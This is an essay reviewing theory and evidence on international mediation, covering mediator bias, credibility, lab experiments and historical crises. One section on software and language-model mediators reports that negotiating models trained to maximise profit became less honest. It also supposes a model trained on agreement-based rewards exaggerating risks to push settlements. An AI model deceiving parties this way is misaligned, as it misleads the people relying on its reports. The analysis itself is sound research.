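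The main case study is Kofi Annan, the former UN secretary-general, who mediated in Kenya after the disputed election of December 2007. Annan insisted that other governments support a single set of talks, so that the parties couldn't look for a more convenient mediator. He warned the parties that he wouldn't stay forever. When they stalled, he suspended the talks and suggested a successor, whom the president's side rejected as biased. The parties then negotiated with more urgency. Annan later mediated in Syria and resigned when both sides violated his peace plan.

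These examples show that a mediator can credibly threaten to leave. Annan suspended talks that were getting nowhere, but the mediator in the model has to do something harder and abandon talks that would succeed with one more proposal. A human mediator would find this hard to justify to the people who would die in the war. A computer program could do it reliably, provided that nobody could override its decision.

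### A laboratory test

Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020) tested the theory with a mediator of this kind in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*. They had 144 people, most of them students, bargain in pairs over 100 points. If a pair fought, the total fell to 70. A strong player facing a weak one got all 70, while two players of the same strength split them equally. In some rounds, the players messaged each other about their strength before making demands. In others, they reported their strength privately to a computer, which followed the best plan from the theory. The researchers showed everyone this plan on a screen.

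In the sessions where half the players were strong, players were more honest with the computer, as the theory predicts. Weak players admitted their weakness to it 57% of the time, compared with 31% when they talked directly to their opponents. But peace was no more common with the computer than with direct talk (55% compared with 57%), although the plan should have produced it 87.5% of the time.

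One main cause was that many weak players still lied, so the computer often received two claims of strength and quit. The other was that strong players who had told the truth rejected more than a third of the equal splits they were offered.

Strong players had good reason to reject equal splits. In the worked example above, a strong party that receives an equal proposal thinks its rival is weak with probability 5/12. War is then worth (5/12 × 0.64) + (7/12 × 0.40) = 0.5 to it, exactly what the proposal offers. If it suspects that even a few weak rivals have lied, it will think a weak rival more likely and prefer to fight. The experiment by Casella and colleagues had the same problem. The best plan leaves no margin for error, so any expected lying makes it rational for strong players to refuse equal splits.

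In theory, a plan that never concealed weakness would have led to peace only 80% of the time, but it would have held up despite some lying. The same trade-off appeared with recommendations in the game of chicken, where the rule with the highest average payoff was also the easiest to disrupt. Casella and colleagues suggest building some slack into the mediator's plan, but they did not test this.

The players also had little incentive to correct their mistakes. In these sessions, 93% of players in the strong role lost less than 5% of their possible payoff by not choosing the best response to how others actually played. Together, these small mistakes led to many more fights.

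In further rounds, the players took turns as mediator. They earned 60 points if both parties accepted their proposal, 20 if either rejected it, and 40 if they declined to make one. The rate of peace fell to 50% with these human mediators, who weren't bound to any plan. When both parties claimed to be strong, the human mediators declined to make a proposal 36% of the time, whereas the computer did so half the time.

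### Why the two theories disagree

Fey and Ramsay found that a mediator adds nothing to direct talks, while Hörner and colleagues found that a mediator can prevent wars. Hörner and colleagues attribute the difference to what the parties are hiding.

In Fey and Ramsay's model, only the country itself knows its cost of fighting, but everyone knows the odds of winning. Each country can therefore work out what war is worth to it without knowing its rival's cost. If country 2 has a low cost, it will reject any settlement that gives it less than 0.5, whatever it believes about country 1. Withholding information about country 1 can't persuade it to accept less, so confidentiality gives the mediator no advantage.

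In the other model, the secret is a party's strength, which affects what war is worth to both sides. War is worth 0.64 to a strong party if its rival is weak and 0.40 if its rival is strong. A strong party that doesn't know its rival's strength may accept a settlement worth 0.5. The mediator can use this uncertainty to protect a weak party that has told the truth.

A mediator should therefore find it easier to get useful answers about hidden weapons or the quality of an army than about a leader's determination. In a lawsuit, likewise, undisclosed evidence changes both sides' prospects in court, while one side's dread of a trial changes only how bad the trial would be for that side. Many real secrets combine the two. A government short of ammunition, for example, is both more likely to lose a war and likely to suffer more in fighting it.

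### What independent knowledge adds

A mediator that can gather its own information doesn't depend on the parties' honesty. In Fey and Ramsay's example, suppose the mediator knows country 2's cost and country 1 believes what the mediator says. Country 1 will then demand 0.5 if the cost is low and 0.9 if it is high. Country 2 accepts in both cases, and the probability of war falls from 50% to zero.

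Only country 1 benefits from this. Its average payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.7, while country 2 still gets 0.5 or 0.1. Country 2 therefore has no reason to help the mediator investigate.

Imperfect evidence can also help, but only if it is accurate enough. Suppose the mediator's evidence about country 2's cost is right 80% of the time. Country 1 will make the smaller demand when the evidence points to a low cost, and war will break out only when the cost is low and the evidence is wrong, which happens 10% of the time. If the evidence is right only 60% of the time, country 1 never reaches the two-thirds confidence it needs to make the smaller demand, so it always makes the larger one and the probability of war stays at 50%.

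Fey and Ramsay think outside evidence is most likely to be available on questions like who would win a war or how much oil lies under a disputed territory. Evidence of a leader's resolve or ideological commitment is much harder to get. They quote the political scientist Kyle Beardsley, who doubts that many mediators both have better intelligence than the combatants and are willing to share it.

Their example of a mediator who did is Robert Gates, an adviser US President George H. W. Bush sent to Pakistan and India during a 1990 crisis over Kashmir. According to the journalist Seymour Hersh, quoted in The Diplomat's *The Forgotten India-Pakistan Nuclear Crisis* (2015), US intelligence believed by late May that Pakistan had assembled at least six nuclear weapons. DNA India reports that Gates told Hersh, "I was convinced that if a war started, it would be nuclear."

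Gates reached Islamabad on 20 May, where he met Pakistan's president and army chief and urged restraint (Varadarajan 2006). He then went to New Delhi to see the Indian prime minister and other ministers. According to Fey and Ramsay, who draw on the work of the political scientist Devin Hagerty, he showed both governments the results of American intelligence and war games and told them that neither would gain from a war. He could tell them what war would do to both sides without relying on either government's account of itself.

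The crisis eased about two weeks after Gates returned to Washington. Hersh credited Gates, according to the Los Angeles Times' *1990 India-Pakistan Nuclear Showdown Detailed in Magazine*. But the timing alone can't establish that Gates's information was the reason. He also spoke for a superpower whose goodwill mattered to both governments, and they might have listened to him even without evidence.

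An earlier crisis, set off by an Indian military exercise called Brasstacks, is a clearer example of passing on a single fact. According to recollections published by ADST (2017), an archive of American diplomats' oral histories, US officials knew from satellites that a Pakistani division was not where India feared it was. They told India this through their ambassadors, without saying where the division was. Participants at a later conference said the information had helped calm the situation. The Americans couldn't hand over the satellite pictures, so India had to decide whether to take their word.

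## Why a neutral mediator may not be believed

The political scientist Andrew Kydd, in *Which Side Are You On?* (2003), worked out when a party in India's position should believe a mediator that has its own information. He concluded that a mediator that wants only peace has a reason to exaggerate the danger of war, so the parties will ignore it. A party can believe a mediator that partly shares its interests.

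### One offer and a hidden cost

In Kydd's model, two countries dispute a territory worth 1. In his numerical example, country 1 holds 0.6 of it and its rival holds 0.4. Country 1 would win a war with probability 0.4 and lose 0.3 from the fighting, so war is worth 0.1 to it. The rival would win with probability 0.6. Only the rival knows how much it would lose from the fighting, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.4. If that loss is below 0.2, the rival would rather fight than keep its 0.4, so there is a 50% chance that it will fight unless it gets more.

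Country 1 makes a single offer, and its rival either accepts it or goes to war. Any rival would accept an offer of 0.6, while an offer of 0.4 would lead to war half the time. Country 1 does best on average by offering 0.55, which leaves a 12.5% risk of war.

The mediator has some evidence about the rival's cost, and it is right 60% of the time. If the evidence suggests that the rival won't fight over the status quo, the probability of this rises from 0.5 to

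(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.6.

If the evidence points the other way, the probability falls to 0.4. The mediator then tells country 1 either "your rival won't fight" or "your rival will fight", and it is free to lie. If country 1 believes the report, it offers 0.50 when told its rival won't fight and 0.583 when told it will.

The table gives the risk of war in each case, assuming that country 1 believes what it hears.

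| | Mediator says the rival won't fight | Mediator says the rival will fight |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence suggests it won't** | 20% | 3.3% |
| **Evidence suggests it will** | 30% | 5% |

A neutral mediator, in Kydd's sense, only wants to avoid war and doesn't care how the countries divide the territory. Warning country 1 that its rival will fight lowers the risk of war whatever the evidence, because country 1 makes a larger offer if it believes the warning. The mediator would therefore always give this warning. Country 1 can work this out, so it learns nothing from the warning, even when it is accurate, and offers 0.55 as before.

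### How much bias honesty requires

A mediator will be honest only if it has some reason to dislike unnecessary concessions. Kydd gives the mediator a payoff of β times country 1's share, minus a cost if there is a war. A neutral mediator has β = 0. If war costs the mediator 0.3, the same as it costs country 1, a mediator with β = 1 has exactly country 1's preferences.

Suppose the evidence suggests that the rival won't fight. If the mediator says so, country 1 ends up with 0.480 of the territory on average, counting its chance of winning a war, compared with 0.416 if the mediator lies. Honesty gains country 1 about 0.064 but raises the risk of war by 16.7 percentage points, which lowers the mediator's payoff by 0.167 × 0.3 = 0.05. The mediator is honest only if 0.064β is greater than 0.05, so β must be at least 0.78.

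Too much bias creates the opposite temptation. If the evidence suggests that the rival will fight, the mediator could say that it won't, to stop country 1 from conceding so much. This lie would gain country 1 about 0.054 of the territory but raise the risk of war by 25 percentage points, which the mediator counts as a loss of 0.075. A mediator with β above 1.38 would tell the lie. Kydd calls such a mediator "more royalist than the king", because country 1 itself would rather make the concession.

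So in this example country 1 can believe a mediator with β between 0.78 and 1.38. Better evidence widens the range. If the evidence were right 80% of the time, any β from 0.38 to 6 would work, because a lie would then be more likely to cause a needless concession or a needless war. A suitable bias still doesn't guarantee that country 1 will listen. If country 1 expects the reports to be meaningless and ignores them, the mediator loses nothing by reporting at random, and this is also an equilibrium.

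With these numbers, mediation doesn't make conflict less likely, although Kydd says that it does in his model. Honest reports lead to a 20% risk of war half the time and a 5% risk the other half. The average is 12.5%, the same as with no mediator. Country 1 gains a little because it concedes less when concessions are less likely to be necessary. Honest reports reduce the average risk only if the evidence is more accurate. The risk falls to 10% if the evidence is right 80% of the time, and to 5% if it is right 90% of the time.

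### Haig and Chernomyrdin

Kydd illustrates the model with two mediators who gave the same kind of warning. In 1982, after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig tried to persuade the Argentine generals to withdraw. He sent an envoy to tell their leader, Leopoldo Galtieri, that without a settlement the British would fight and the United States would support them. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight."

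Haig was telling the truth when he warned Argentina that Britain would fight. But he later wrote that he sympathized with the British, although he had tried to act impartially. Someone who wanted Argentina to leave the islands would have given the same warning even if he thought Britain was bluffing. According to Kydd, true neutrality would not have solved this problem.

In 1999, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin visited the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević while NATO was bombing Serbia over its campaign in Kosovo. The Russians told Milošević to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously, and he accepted NATO's latest proposals. Russia was known to sympathise with Serbia and would have had reason to tell him if it had thought NATO was bluffing. Kydd thinks this is why Milošević believed the warning.

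Both cases have other explanations. Kydd himself cites a study by Andrew Stigler, who argued that Russia no longer shared Milošević's aims by then and that the threat of invasion mattered little. The bombing had also been growing heavier for months, which gave Milošević a reason to settle whatever the Russians said. In *Biased Mediators in Conflict Resolution* (2023), Salamanca thinks it more plausible that the British government itself had convinced Haig of its resolve. If so, Haig was largely passing on a claim that Britain would have made anyway.

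The Falklands case also shows why suitable mediators are rare. In the model, the mediator must favour the listener and know something about the other side. Haig knew the British well from long association with them, but Kydd thinks this also made him sympathise with them. People who know one side well enough to judge its resolve often come to share its views.

### Rauchhaus's impartial mediator

In *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management*, Rauchhaus (2006) based a model on an early draft of Kydd's and concluded that impartial mediators generally do better than biased ones. He also tested this claim on historical disputes. The two models define neutrality differently, which is why they seem to contradict each other.

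Kydd's neutral mediator is indifferent between all peaceful settlements. Rauchhaus's impartial mediator has a favourite settlement, which lies somewhere between the two the parties are considering. In the example above, believable reports lead to offers of 0.50 or 0.583. A mediator whose favourite offer was 0.51 would be impartial by Rauchhaus's definition. It would also have a reason not to exaggerate the danger, because a false warning would move the offer further from its favourite, from 0.50 to 0.583.

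*The Honest Broker* (Kydd 2005) accepts this explanation and notes that, in both models, nobody should believe a mediator that cares only about avoiding war. A mediator can be credible because it wants a fair division, but only if it wants this enough to accept some risk of war. Telling the parties that it has no view on the outcome makes it less believable.

### Vouching for each side

*The Honest Broker* also examines how a mediator can help when the parties distrust each other. In its model, two sides have agreed on a peace plan, and each can cooperate by carrying it out or defect by exploiting the other's good faith. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if both defect, each gets 0. A side that cooperates alone loses, while one that defects alone gets an amount that only it knows. If this amount is no more than 1, Kydd calls the side trustworthy, because it is willing to cooperate if it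 expects the other to do so. If the amount is more than 1, the side will defect whatever it expects the other to do. The mediator has evidence from each side's past conduct and privately tells each side whether the other is likely to be trustworthy.

A mediator must again have a reason to give unwelcome news. Suppose the first side will cooperate only if the mediator vouches for the second. The mediator gains 1 if both cooperate, gets 0 if neither does, and loses 3 if the second exploits the first. If the second side will cooperate with probability q, vouching for it gives the mediator an average of

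q − 3(1 − q),

which is positive only if q is above 0.75. The mediator will therefore vouch for a side that is 90% likely to cooperate and refuse to vouch for one that is 50% likely. If exploitation cost the mediator nothing, it would vouch for anyone.

Kydd proves that in a single round, a mediator can be honest with both sides only if it would rather see the deal collapse than have either side exploit the other. A biased mediator does not meet this condition. It can honestly tell its favourite whether to trust the other side, but it will always encourage the other side to trust its favourite. Bias therefore hurts a mediator who has to reassure both sides, although it helps when the mediator has to convince one side that its rival will fight.

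In a war, a mediator may dislike this exploitation because it prefers moderate settlements, and a side that breaks a truce makes a one-sided victory more likely. The mediator must also not be too averse to war, or it will say whatever keeps the peace. Kydd applies this to George Mitchell, the former US senator who mediated in Northern Ireland and assured the parties that his only interest was to help them and the people there. If that were literally true, he would have been a poor guide to whom they could trust.

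### Reputation and the cost of getting caught

A mediator that expects to work again has another reason to be honest. When Kydd's trust game is repeated, the parties permanently stop hiring a mediator once it vouches for a side that then defects. The mediator could keep its job by always warning each side against the other, but it would then give up the rewards of successful deals. If it values future work enough, telling the truth can be its best policy, even if it is indifferent to exploitation or somewhat biased. The published version, Kydd (2006), keeps this result, and in both versions reputation can offset only a limited bias.

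Concern for reputation does least to keep a mediator honest when the stakes are high. When Bill Clinton brought Israeli and Palestinian leaders together at Camp David in 2000, he stood to gain enormously from success and could hardly expect another such chance. Kydd thinks that the UN and countries that specialise in mediation, such as the Scandinavian states, have more reason to protect their record.

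*A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, by Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, similarly extends the 2003 model by subtracting a penalty for lying from the mediator's payoff. The penalty is the probability of getting caught multiplied by the size of the lie. Once this probability is high enough, even a neutral mediator tells the truth. Crescenzi and colleagues expect the probability of getting caught to be higher when the disputing states belong to many of the same international organisations and when the mediator is a democracy, whose leaders face a free press and voters. In 1852, for example, the US Senate demanded the details of an American envoy's mission to mediate between Haiti and St. Domingo, and the *New York Times* printed his instructions in full.

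In Kydd's example, a neutral mediator who lies about a rival that seems unlikely to fight reduces the risk of war from 20% to 3.3%, so the lie prevents a war about one time in six. If the mediator also has a one in six chance of getting caught, the risk of exposure will deter it only if exposure would be worse for it than a war, so a mediator who dreads war will still be tempted to lie.

This lie is also hard to detect. If the mediator says that the rival will fight, country 1 makes a larger offer and the rival usually accepts it, so nobody learns whether the rival would have fought if offered less. But a mediator who vouches for an untrustworthy party may be found out when that party defects. Reputation should therefore do more to keep mediators honest about who keeps promises than about who would go to war.

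### Why a party might accept a mediator that favours its rival

A biased mediator can only help if both parties let it in. Salamanca finds that this depends on how far the parties' interests conflict.

In Salamanca's model, one party, such as a rebel group, has private information about its strength. The other, such as a government, must decide how much to concede. The mediator collects the rebels' information and passes on a blurred version of it, following a plan that both sides know. The mediator is biased if it chooses the plan that maximizes one side's average payoff.

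If the two sides' interests are close enough and the rebels are unlikely to gain by lying, the best plan is the same whichever side the mediator favours. If their interests are further apart, a mediator that favours the rebels protects them by telling the government nothing. Only a mediator that favours the government can then be effective, but the rebels will probably reject it because any information it passed on would hurt them. When the conflict of interest is milder, only some rebels would like to refuse a mediator that favours the government, and they accept anyway because refusing would show the government that they had something to hide.

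*Biased Mediation* (Kim and Lee, 2024) finds that parties with important private information will accept a biased mediator if the bias isn't too strong. Once accepted, a biased mediator can prevent war as well as an unbiased one. It gives the party it favours a larger share and compensates the other with a better chance of a peaceful settlement. Like the choice of a plan, a party's choice of mediator may reveal information about its position. In *Endogenous Choice of a Mediator* (Kim, 2014), this is the main factor in which mediator a party chooses.

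### The mediator as an automaton

Salamanca's mediator can favour one side and still be trustworthy because it is bound to its plan, while Kydd's mediator has no such commitment. This difference explains much of the disagreement between the theories. Kydd had already objected to the other approach in a footnote to his 2003 article.

Kydd was criticizing models of mediation from mechanism design, the branch of economics that works out which rules lead self-interested people to a desired outcome. In these models, a mediator collects private reports and issues instructions according to a fixed rule. Kydd wrote that such a mediator is "really an automaton, not an actor with preferences and beliefs". To keep the parties honest, it must sometimes let a conflict happen after learning enough to prevent it. He doubted that a mediator in international relations would do this, because mediators there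 are people or governments who want, among other things, to prevent conflict.

The objection applies directly to the mediator who must abandon talks between two strong parties even though both would accept an equal split. It shows that few human mediators could carry out the theory's plans, not that the theory is wrong. Without a commitment to follow those plans, much of the benefit can disappear. Dai and Merotto compare their committed mediator with firms that announce their information publicly. In some markets where each firm has private information about demand, firms learn nothing from the announcements, but the mediator can still get honest reports by rewarding firms with information.

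### What changes when the mediator is software

A computer program can be the automaton that Kydd thought unrealistic. If its code makes it report whatever its evidence suggests, and the parties can verify this, they can believe it even though it favours neither of them. It can also give both sides credible warnings. A human mediator who relies on bias to be believed could do this only in special cases, such as when they share one side's aims on one issue and the other side's on another.

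Such a program would still need good evidence. In Kydd's example, honest reports that are right only 60% of the time may not prevent any wars. Software could have an advantage over human mediators in some settings. The system in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) helped people prepare for mediation, and its estimates of their preferences had 36% less error than human mediators' estimates. People preparing for their own mediation have less reason to mislead the system than a government that wants to hide its willingness to fight.

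A language model is a more doubtful case, because its behaviour comes from training and its developers may have rewarded it for getting parties to agree. In *ProMediConv*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to mediate legal disputes, first on 972 real cases and then on simulated ones in which another AI system scored its progress. They evaluated mediators on how often and how quickly disputes were settled, how far each case had progressed by the end, and how much the parties' attitudes improved. None of these measures checks whether the mediator told one party the truth about another. A mediator trained only on such scores would have much the same incentives as Kydd's neutral mediator, although Wei and colleagues did not test whether theirs became less honest.

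Experiments with bargaining agents suggest this danger is real. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had language models negotiate prices and rated their honesty about their own limits from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true. Five ordinary models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 when they knew both sides' limits and the other side did not. The researchers then trained a small model to maximise its profit. It became a better negotiator but less honest, although the training did not directly reward deception. A mediator rewarded for agreements instead of profits could also become less honest, but the experiment did not include mediators.

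Binding the program to a rule would not fully solve this. Suppose the rule is to warn country 1 whenever a language model estimates that the rival is more likely than not to fight. The program could follow the rule while the model, trained to produce agreements, overestimated the danger every time. The parties would need evidence that the estimates are accurate, as well as proof that the program follows its rule. They could look at past cases. If the mediator warned of war in nearly all of them when about half of the rivals would have fought, its estimates are probably too high.

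Without such evidence, a country that suspects the program of exaggerating the danger will discount its warnings but can still trust its reassurances. Suppose country 1 thinks the program is equally likely to be honest or to warn of war every time. After a warning, it lowers its estimate of the probability that the rival won't fight from 0.5 to about 0.47, compared with 0.4 if it fully trusted the program. But if the program says the rival won't fight, country 1 can trust it fully, because a program that always warned of war would never say this.

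A mediator can avoid part of the problem by making proposals that the parties can judge for themselves. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), Yang and Nyarko had pairs of people negotiate the sale of a web domain. In half the experiment, a language model then interviewed both sides separately and proposed an improved deal, which replaced the original only if both accepted it. People in these pairs rated their satisfaction with the final agreement 0.74 points higher on a 7-point scale and thought the agreement was fairer. They could compare the new deal with the one they already had, so they didn't have to believe anything the model said about the other side. Country 1 has no existing deal to fall back on. If it rejects a proposed concession, it may face a war, and to judge that risk it has to know whether its rival will fight.

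## What the record of state mediation shows

Governments have mediated often enough for researchers to test these theories on real disputes. Fey and Ramsay cite a count by Wilkenfeld and colleagues that found a mediator in 30% of international crises between 1918 and 1996. If the theories are right, mediators with information of their own should succeed more often than go-betweens, and success should depend on whom the mediator favours. The evidence mostly supports the prediction about information, but the findings on bias are mixed, partly because researchers define bias differently.

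### Mediators with information of their own

Burcu Savun tested the value of outside information most directly, in *Information, Bias, and Mediation Success* (2008). She couldn't observe what mediators knew, so she used their connections as a stand-in. A country scored higher if it had diplomats in the disputing countries, traded with them, or had formal military alliances with them. She estimated how likely a third party with each score was to mediate, and how likely its mediation was to succeed. Fey and Ramsay report her results.

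| Mediator's information | Probability of mediating | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| **Low** | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| **Medium** | 23.1% | 18.2% |
| **High** | 55.9% | 39.7% |

The best-informed mediators were 28 times as likely to succeed as those with no information. Fey and Ramsay regard this as strong support for their theory, but the table compares mediators only with each other, so it doesn't show how the same countries would have done by talking directly.

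The connections may also have helped in other ways. A trading partner can offer or withhold trade, and an ally can promise protection. A country with an embassy, trade and an alliance at stake will probably also try harder. Some of the effect that Savun credits to information could therefore be due to leverage or effort.

*Third party knowledge and success in civil war mediation* (2020) examines how well diplomats know the country, the combatants and the earlier attempts at mediation. Using peace agreements from 1989 to 2005, it finds that such knowledge makes a significant difference to whether mediation succeeds.

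### Go-betweens and hosts

An influential 1996 study by the political scientist William Dixon seemed to show that mediation works. His data covered 688 crises between 1937 and 1984. Each crisis was divided into phases, such as the period before any fighting and the fighting itself, with a record of what third parties did in each. Among the 1,683 phases with a known outcome, those with mediation ended in a settlement more often.

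Fey and Ramsay thought Dixon's categories were too broad to test their theorem. His "settlements" included partial agreements and disputes that faded away or merged into a larger conflict. His "mediation" included binding arbitration and what the dataset calls conciliation (getting negotiations to happen). They therefore changed the analysis step by step.

The table converts their estimates into changes in the odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Doubling the odds turns a 20% chance into a 33% chance.

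| Outcome and comparison | Type of mediation | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| **Any settlement, across all phases** | All | 2.0 |
| **End of the dispute, across all phases** | All | 1.1 (not significant) |
| **End of the dispute, between phases of the same dispute** | All | 1.7 |
| **End of the dispute, between phases of the same dispute** | Go-betweens without earlier fact-finding | 1.5 (not significant) |
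| **End of the dispute, between phases of the same dispute** | Arbitration and conciliation | 2.0 |

Fey and Ramsay conclude that go-betweens who rely on the parties for information have no significant effect, as their theorem predicts, but the estimate is very imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% range for the odds ratio from about 0.6 to 3.6, so these go-betweens might have cut the odds of peace by 40% or more than tripled them. The range for arbitration and conciliation, 1.0 to 3.8, mostly overlaps with this one. The data are compatible with the theorem, but they can't establish that one kind of mediation works better than the other.

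The classification is also rough. Fey and Ramsay counted a mediator as uninformed if no third party had yet done fact-finding in that crisis, but some of these mediators surely had their own intelligence. They point out that this error works against their prediction, since including informed mediators should have raised the uninformed group's success rate.

More modest help had a larger and clearer effect. When third parties only made it easier for the two sides to talk, for example by providing a place to meet, the odds that the dispute would end nearly tripled. Fey and Ramsay note that some governments need this help because they have no embassies in each other's capitals or can't risk being seen talking. Norway, for instance, gave the Israeli government cover for secret talks with the Palestinians that led to the Oslo Accords. Still, parties that agree to meet may already be closer to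 a settlement.

*Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management* draws on the same dispute data but is much more positive. In it, Rauchhaus found that mediation aimed at the parties' private information was highly effective and worked better than other interventions, including coercion. Fey and Ramsay reply that these results include both mediators with independent knowledge and mediators without it. They also cite a study by Quinn and colleagues of ethnic crises in Africa, in which parties whose mediator only facilitated talks were less likely to compromise than parties without a mediator.

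### How a helpful mediator can look harmful

That last result could mean that facilitators do damage or that they get the worst disputes. Gartner and Bercovitch, in *Overcoming obstacles to peace*, separate a selection effect from a process effect. The selection effect is that mediators get the tough cases, whose settlements tend to collapse early. The process effect is that mediation helps the parties resolve the underlying issues, which makes settlements last longer. A simple comparison of mediated and unmediated disputes mixes the two.

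In an invented example of 200 disputes, half are easy and half are hard. Governments usually settle the easy ones themselves and call a mediator for the hard ones.

| | With a mediator | Settled | Without a mediator | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy disputes** | 20 | 18 (90%) | 80 | 64 (80%) |
| **Hard disputes** | 80 | 24 (30%) | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| **All disputes** | 100 | 42 (42%) | 100 | 68 (68%) |

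The mediator raises the chance of a settlement by 10 percentage points in both kinds of dispute. But in the bottom row mediation appears to lower that chance sharply, because 80 of the mediator's 100 disputes were hard.

A researcher who knew which disputes were hard could compare disputes of similar difficulty and find the 10 points. Some signs of difficulty, such as battle deaths, are easy to measure. Menninga, in *Multiparty mediation in civil war*, finds that more mediators get involved as battle deaths rise, so a researcher who ignored the deaths could wrongly blame the extra mediators for the failures that followed. Other signs, such as how much two leaders hate each other, may be obvious to the governments but missing from the data.

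Fey and Ramsay partly addressed this problem by comparing phases of the same dispute, which removes the influence of anything that stays constant, such as geography or an old grievance. But timing can still mislead. If mediators tend to arrive when both armies are exhausted, they will get credit for the effects of that exhaustion.

Savun instead used a selection model, which jointly estimates who gets a mediator and who reaches a settlement, and allows unmeasured factors to affect both. The method works best if the researcher can find a factor that affects whether a mediator comes but doesn't otherwise affect the outcome. Such factors are rare in diplomacy, and without one the results depend heavily on the model's mathematical assumptions.

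Accounting for which cases mediators take on can change the conclusion. Gartner's *The influence of directive strategies on settlement duration* examines mediators who push the parties towards a settlement. A standard analysis shows no effect on how long settlements last. Gartner argues that this result is misleading because such mediators take on worse cases but also improve them, and the two effects can offset each other.

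Selection can also make mediators look better than they are. Clayton, in *Relative rebel strength and the onset and outcome of civil war mediation*, argues that governments facing strong rebels have more to fear from continued war, which makes both mediation and a settlement more likely. Some of mediation's apparent effect on settlements would then be due to the rebels' strength. Svensson (2013), in *Research on Bias in Mediation*, reports that mediators from inside the country, such as religious leaders, raise the chance of a settlement but tend to pick the easiest conflicts.

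Crescenzi and colleagues found something similar in disputes over land, sea and rivers in the Western Hemisphere between 1816 and 2001. Third parties got involved and succeeded more often when they were democracies and when the disputants belonged to many of the same international organisations. This fits the theory that mediators are more honest when they risk being caught lying. But the effect on success depended on which disputes got a mediator, and Crescenzi and colleagues infer that governments can to some extent foresee when mediation will work.

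These findings are consistent with mediators getting hard cases. Governments may settle the easiest disputes alone and not seek a mediator for the hopeless ones, which would leave mediators with the disputes in between. This could make mediators look better or worse than they are, depending on how many disputes of each kind there were.

Selection can also determine who offers to mediate. Beber (2012) argues in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias* that third parties likely to resolve a dispute are unlikely to offer their services. If so, the historical record mostly shows what less suitable mediators achieved. The argument depends on the claim that biased mediators are relatively ineffective, for which Beber offers qualitative evidence.

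Savun's results seem to show the opposite, since the best-connected third parties were the most likely to mediate and to succeed. Both findings could be right if connections help mediation but favouring one side harms it. To check this, we need to know what each study counts as bias.

### What counts as a biased mediator

*Bargaining, Bias and Peace Brokers* (Svensson, 2007) covers all armed conflicts within states from 1989 to 2003. Svensson found that mediators on the government's side made a negotiated settlement more likely, while mediators on the rebels' side had no significant effect. This is hard to reconcile with Beber's conclusion.

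Svensson's explanation is that a settlement requires more trust from the government than from the rebels. The government gives up some of its authority, while the rebels gain legitimacy, time and access to official institutions, which they could later use against it. Their promise not to do so isn't very credible. A mediator that has supported the government has a reason to protect it, so its presence makes the settlement less frightening to the government. This explanation has little to do with whether anyone believes the mediator's reports, which was the issue in Kydd's first model.

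Svensson counts a mediator as biased if it has supported one of the sides in the past. When there are several mediators, he counts the mediation as biased if any one of them is. Some of the success he attributes to biased mediators may therefore be due to biased and neutral mediators working together. He acknowledges that neutral mediators may be particularly effective when they work with biased ones.

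Menninga (2024), in *Bias and balance in civil war mediation*, reports that almost half of the mediation efforts in civil wars between 1989 and 2005 involved more than one mediator. She adds up the biases of all the mediators in a team, so one who favours the government and another who favours the rebels can balance each other. Balanced teams were more likely to get an agreement, but only if they were small. Menninga argues that balance gives each side an ally among the mediators who can reassure it.

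A team like this is biased by Svensson's measure but balanced by Menninga's, so researchers could count the same successful mediation as evidence for bias or for even-handedness, depending on which measure they use.

Menninga summarises Savun's distinction between two kinds of bias that a single mediator can have. Absolute bias is how far the mediator leans towards one side, whatever it thinks of the other. Relative bias is how much more it favours one side than the other. Suppose we score a mediator's friendship with each side from 0 to 10. A mediator that scores 8 with one side and 7 with the other has a strong absolute bias but hardly any relative bias, while one that scores 0 with both has neither. Savun argues that relative bias matters more for the outcome.

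These two mediators look almost equally neutral if we measure only relative bias, but the one friendly to both sides probably knows more about the dispute and cares more about the result. *Leanings and Dealings* suggests that this difference matters. It examines all mediation of civil wars by international organisations from 1975 to 2004, and finds that organisations whose members supported both sides did better than those whose members took no interest.

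Lee (2013), in *Mediator Impartiality and Mediator Interest*, examined 294 mediations by governments in disputes between states from 1945 to 1999 and scored each mediator separately for impartiality and for its interest in the dispute. Neither score predicted success alone, but their sum did. Lee's explanation is that impartiality makes the parties trust a mediator to be fair, while interest makes them trust it to use its resources.

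Mediators' indifference could explain much of the disagreement over whether impartiality helps. The countries that care most about a dispute often favour one side, so the most impartial mediators will tend to be those that care least. A study that measured only impartiality could find no effect, even if impartiality helped, because indifference would cancel the benefit.

The parties' view of a mediator may differ from all these measures. Norway had no history of supporting the Tamil Tigers when it mediated in Sri Lanka's civil war. To make talks between unequal sides workable, it supported the rebels' peace organisation, and many in the Sinhalese majority concluded that it favoured the rebels. Svensson describes this as a general dilemma, because treating unequal parties alike weakens the weaker one, but helping that party looks like taking sides.

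### Signing an agreement and keeping the peace

Researchers also disagree about what counts as success. Rauchhaus counted disputes that ended, and Svensson's 2007 study counted settlements. Svensson later examined what settlements contained. He studied all peace agreements since 1989 and found that biased mediators were better than neutral ones at securing terms such as power-sharing, the return of displaced civilians and security guarantees from third parties.

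Mediators biased toward the rebels didn't make settlements more likely, but the agreements they helped write more often included political power-sharing and security guarantees. Mediators biased toward the government more often secured territorial power-sharing and amnesties for the government side. Which bias works better therefore depends on whether we are judging the likelihood of a settlement or its terms.

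Svensson regards these agreements as better because earlier research linked such terms to lasting peace. The terms are a reasonable basis for expecting peace to last, but they don't measure how long it did. He also takes seriously the concern that the amnesties may let people who abused human rights go free.

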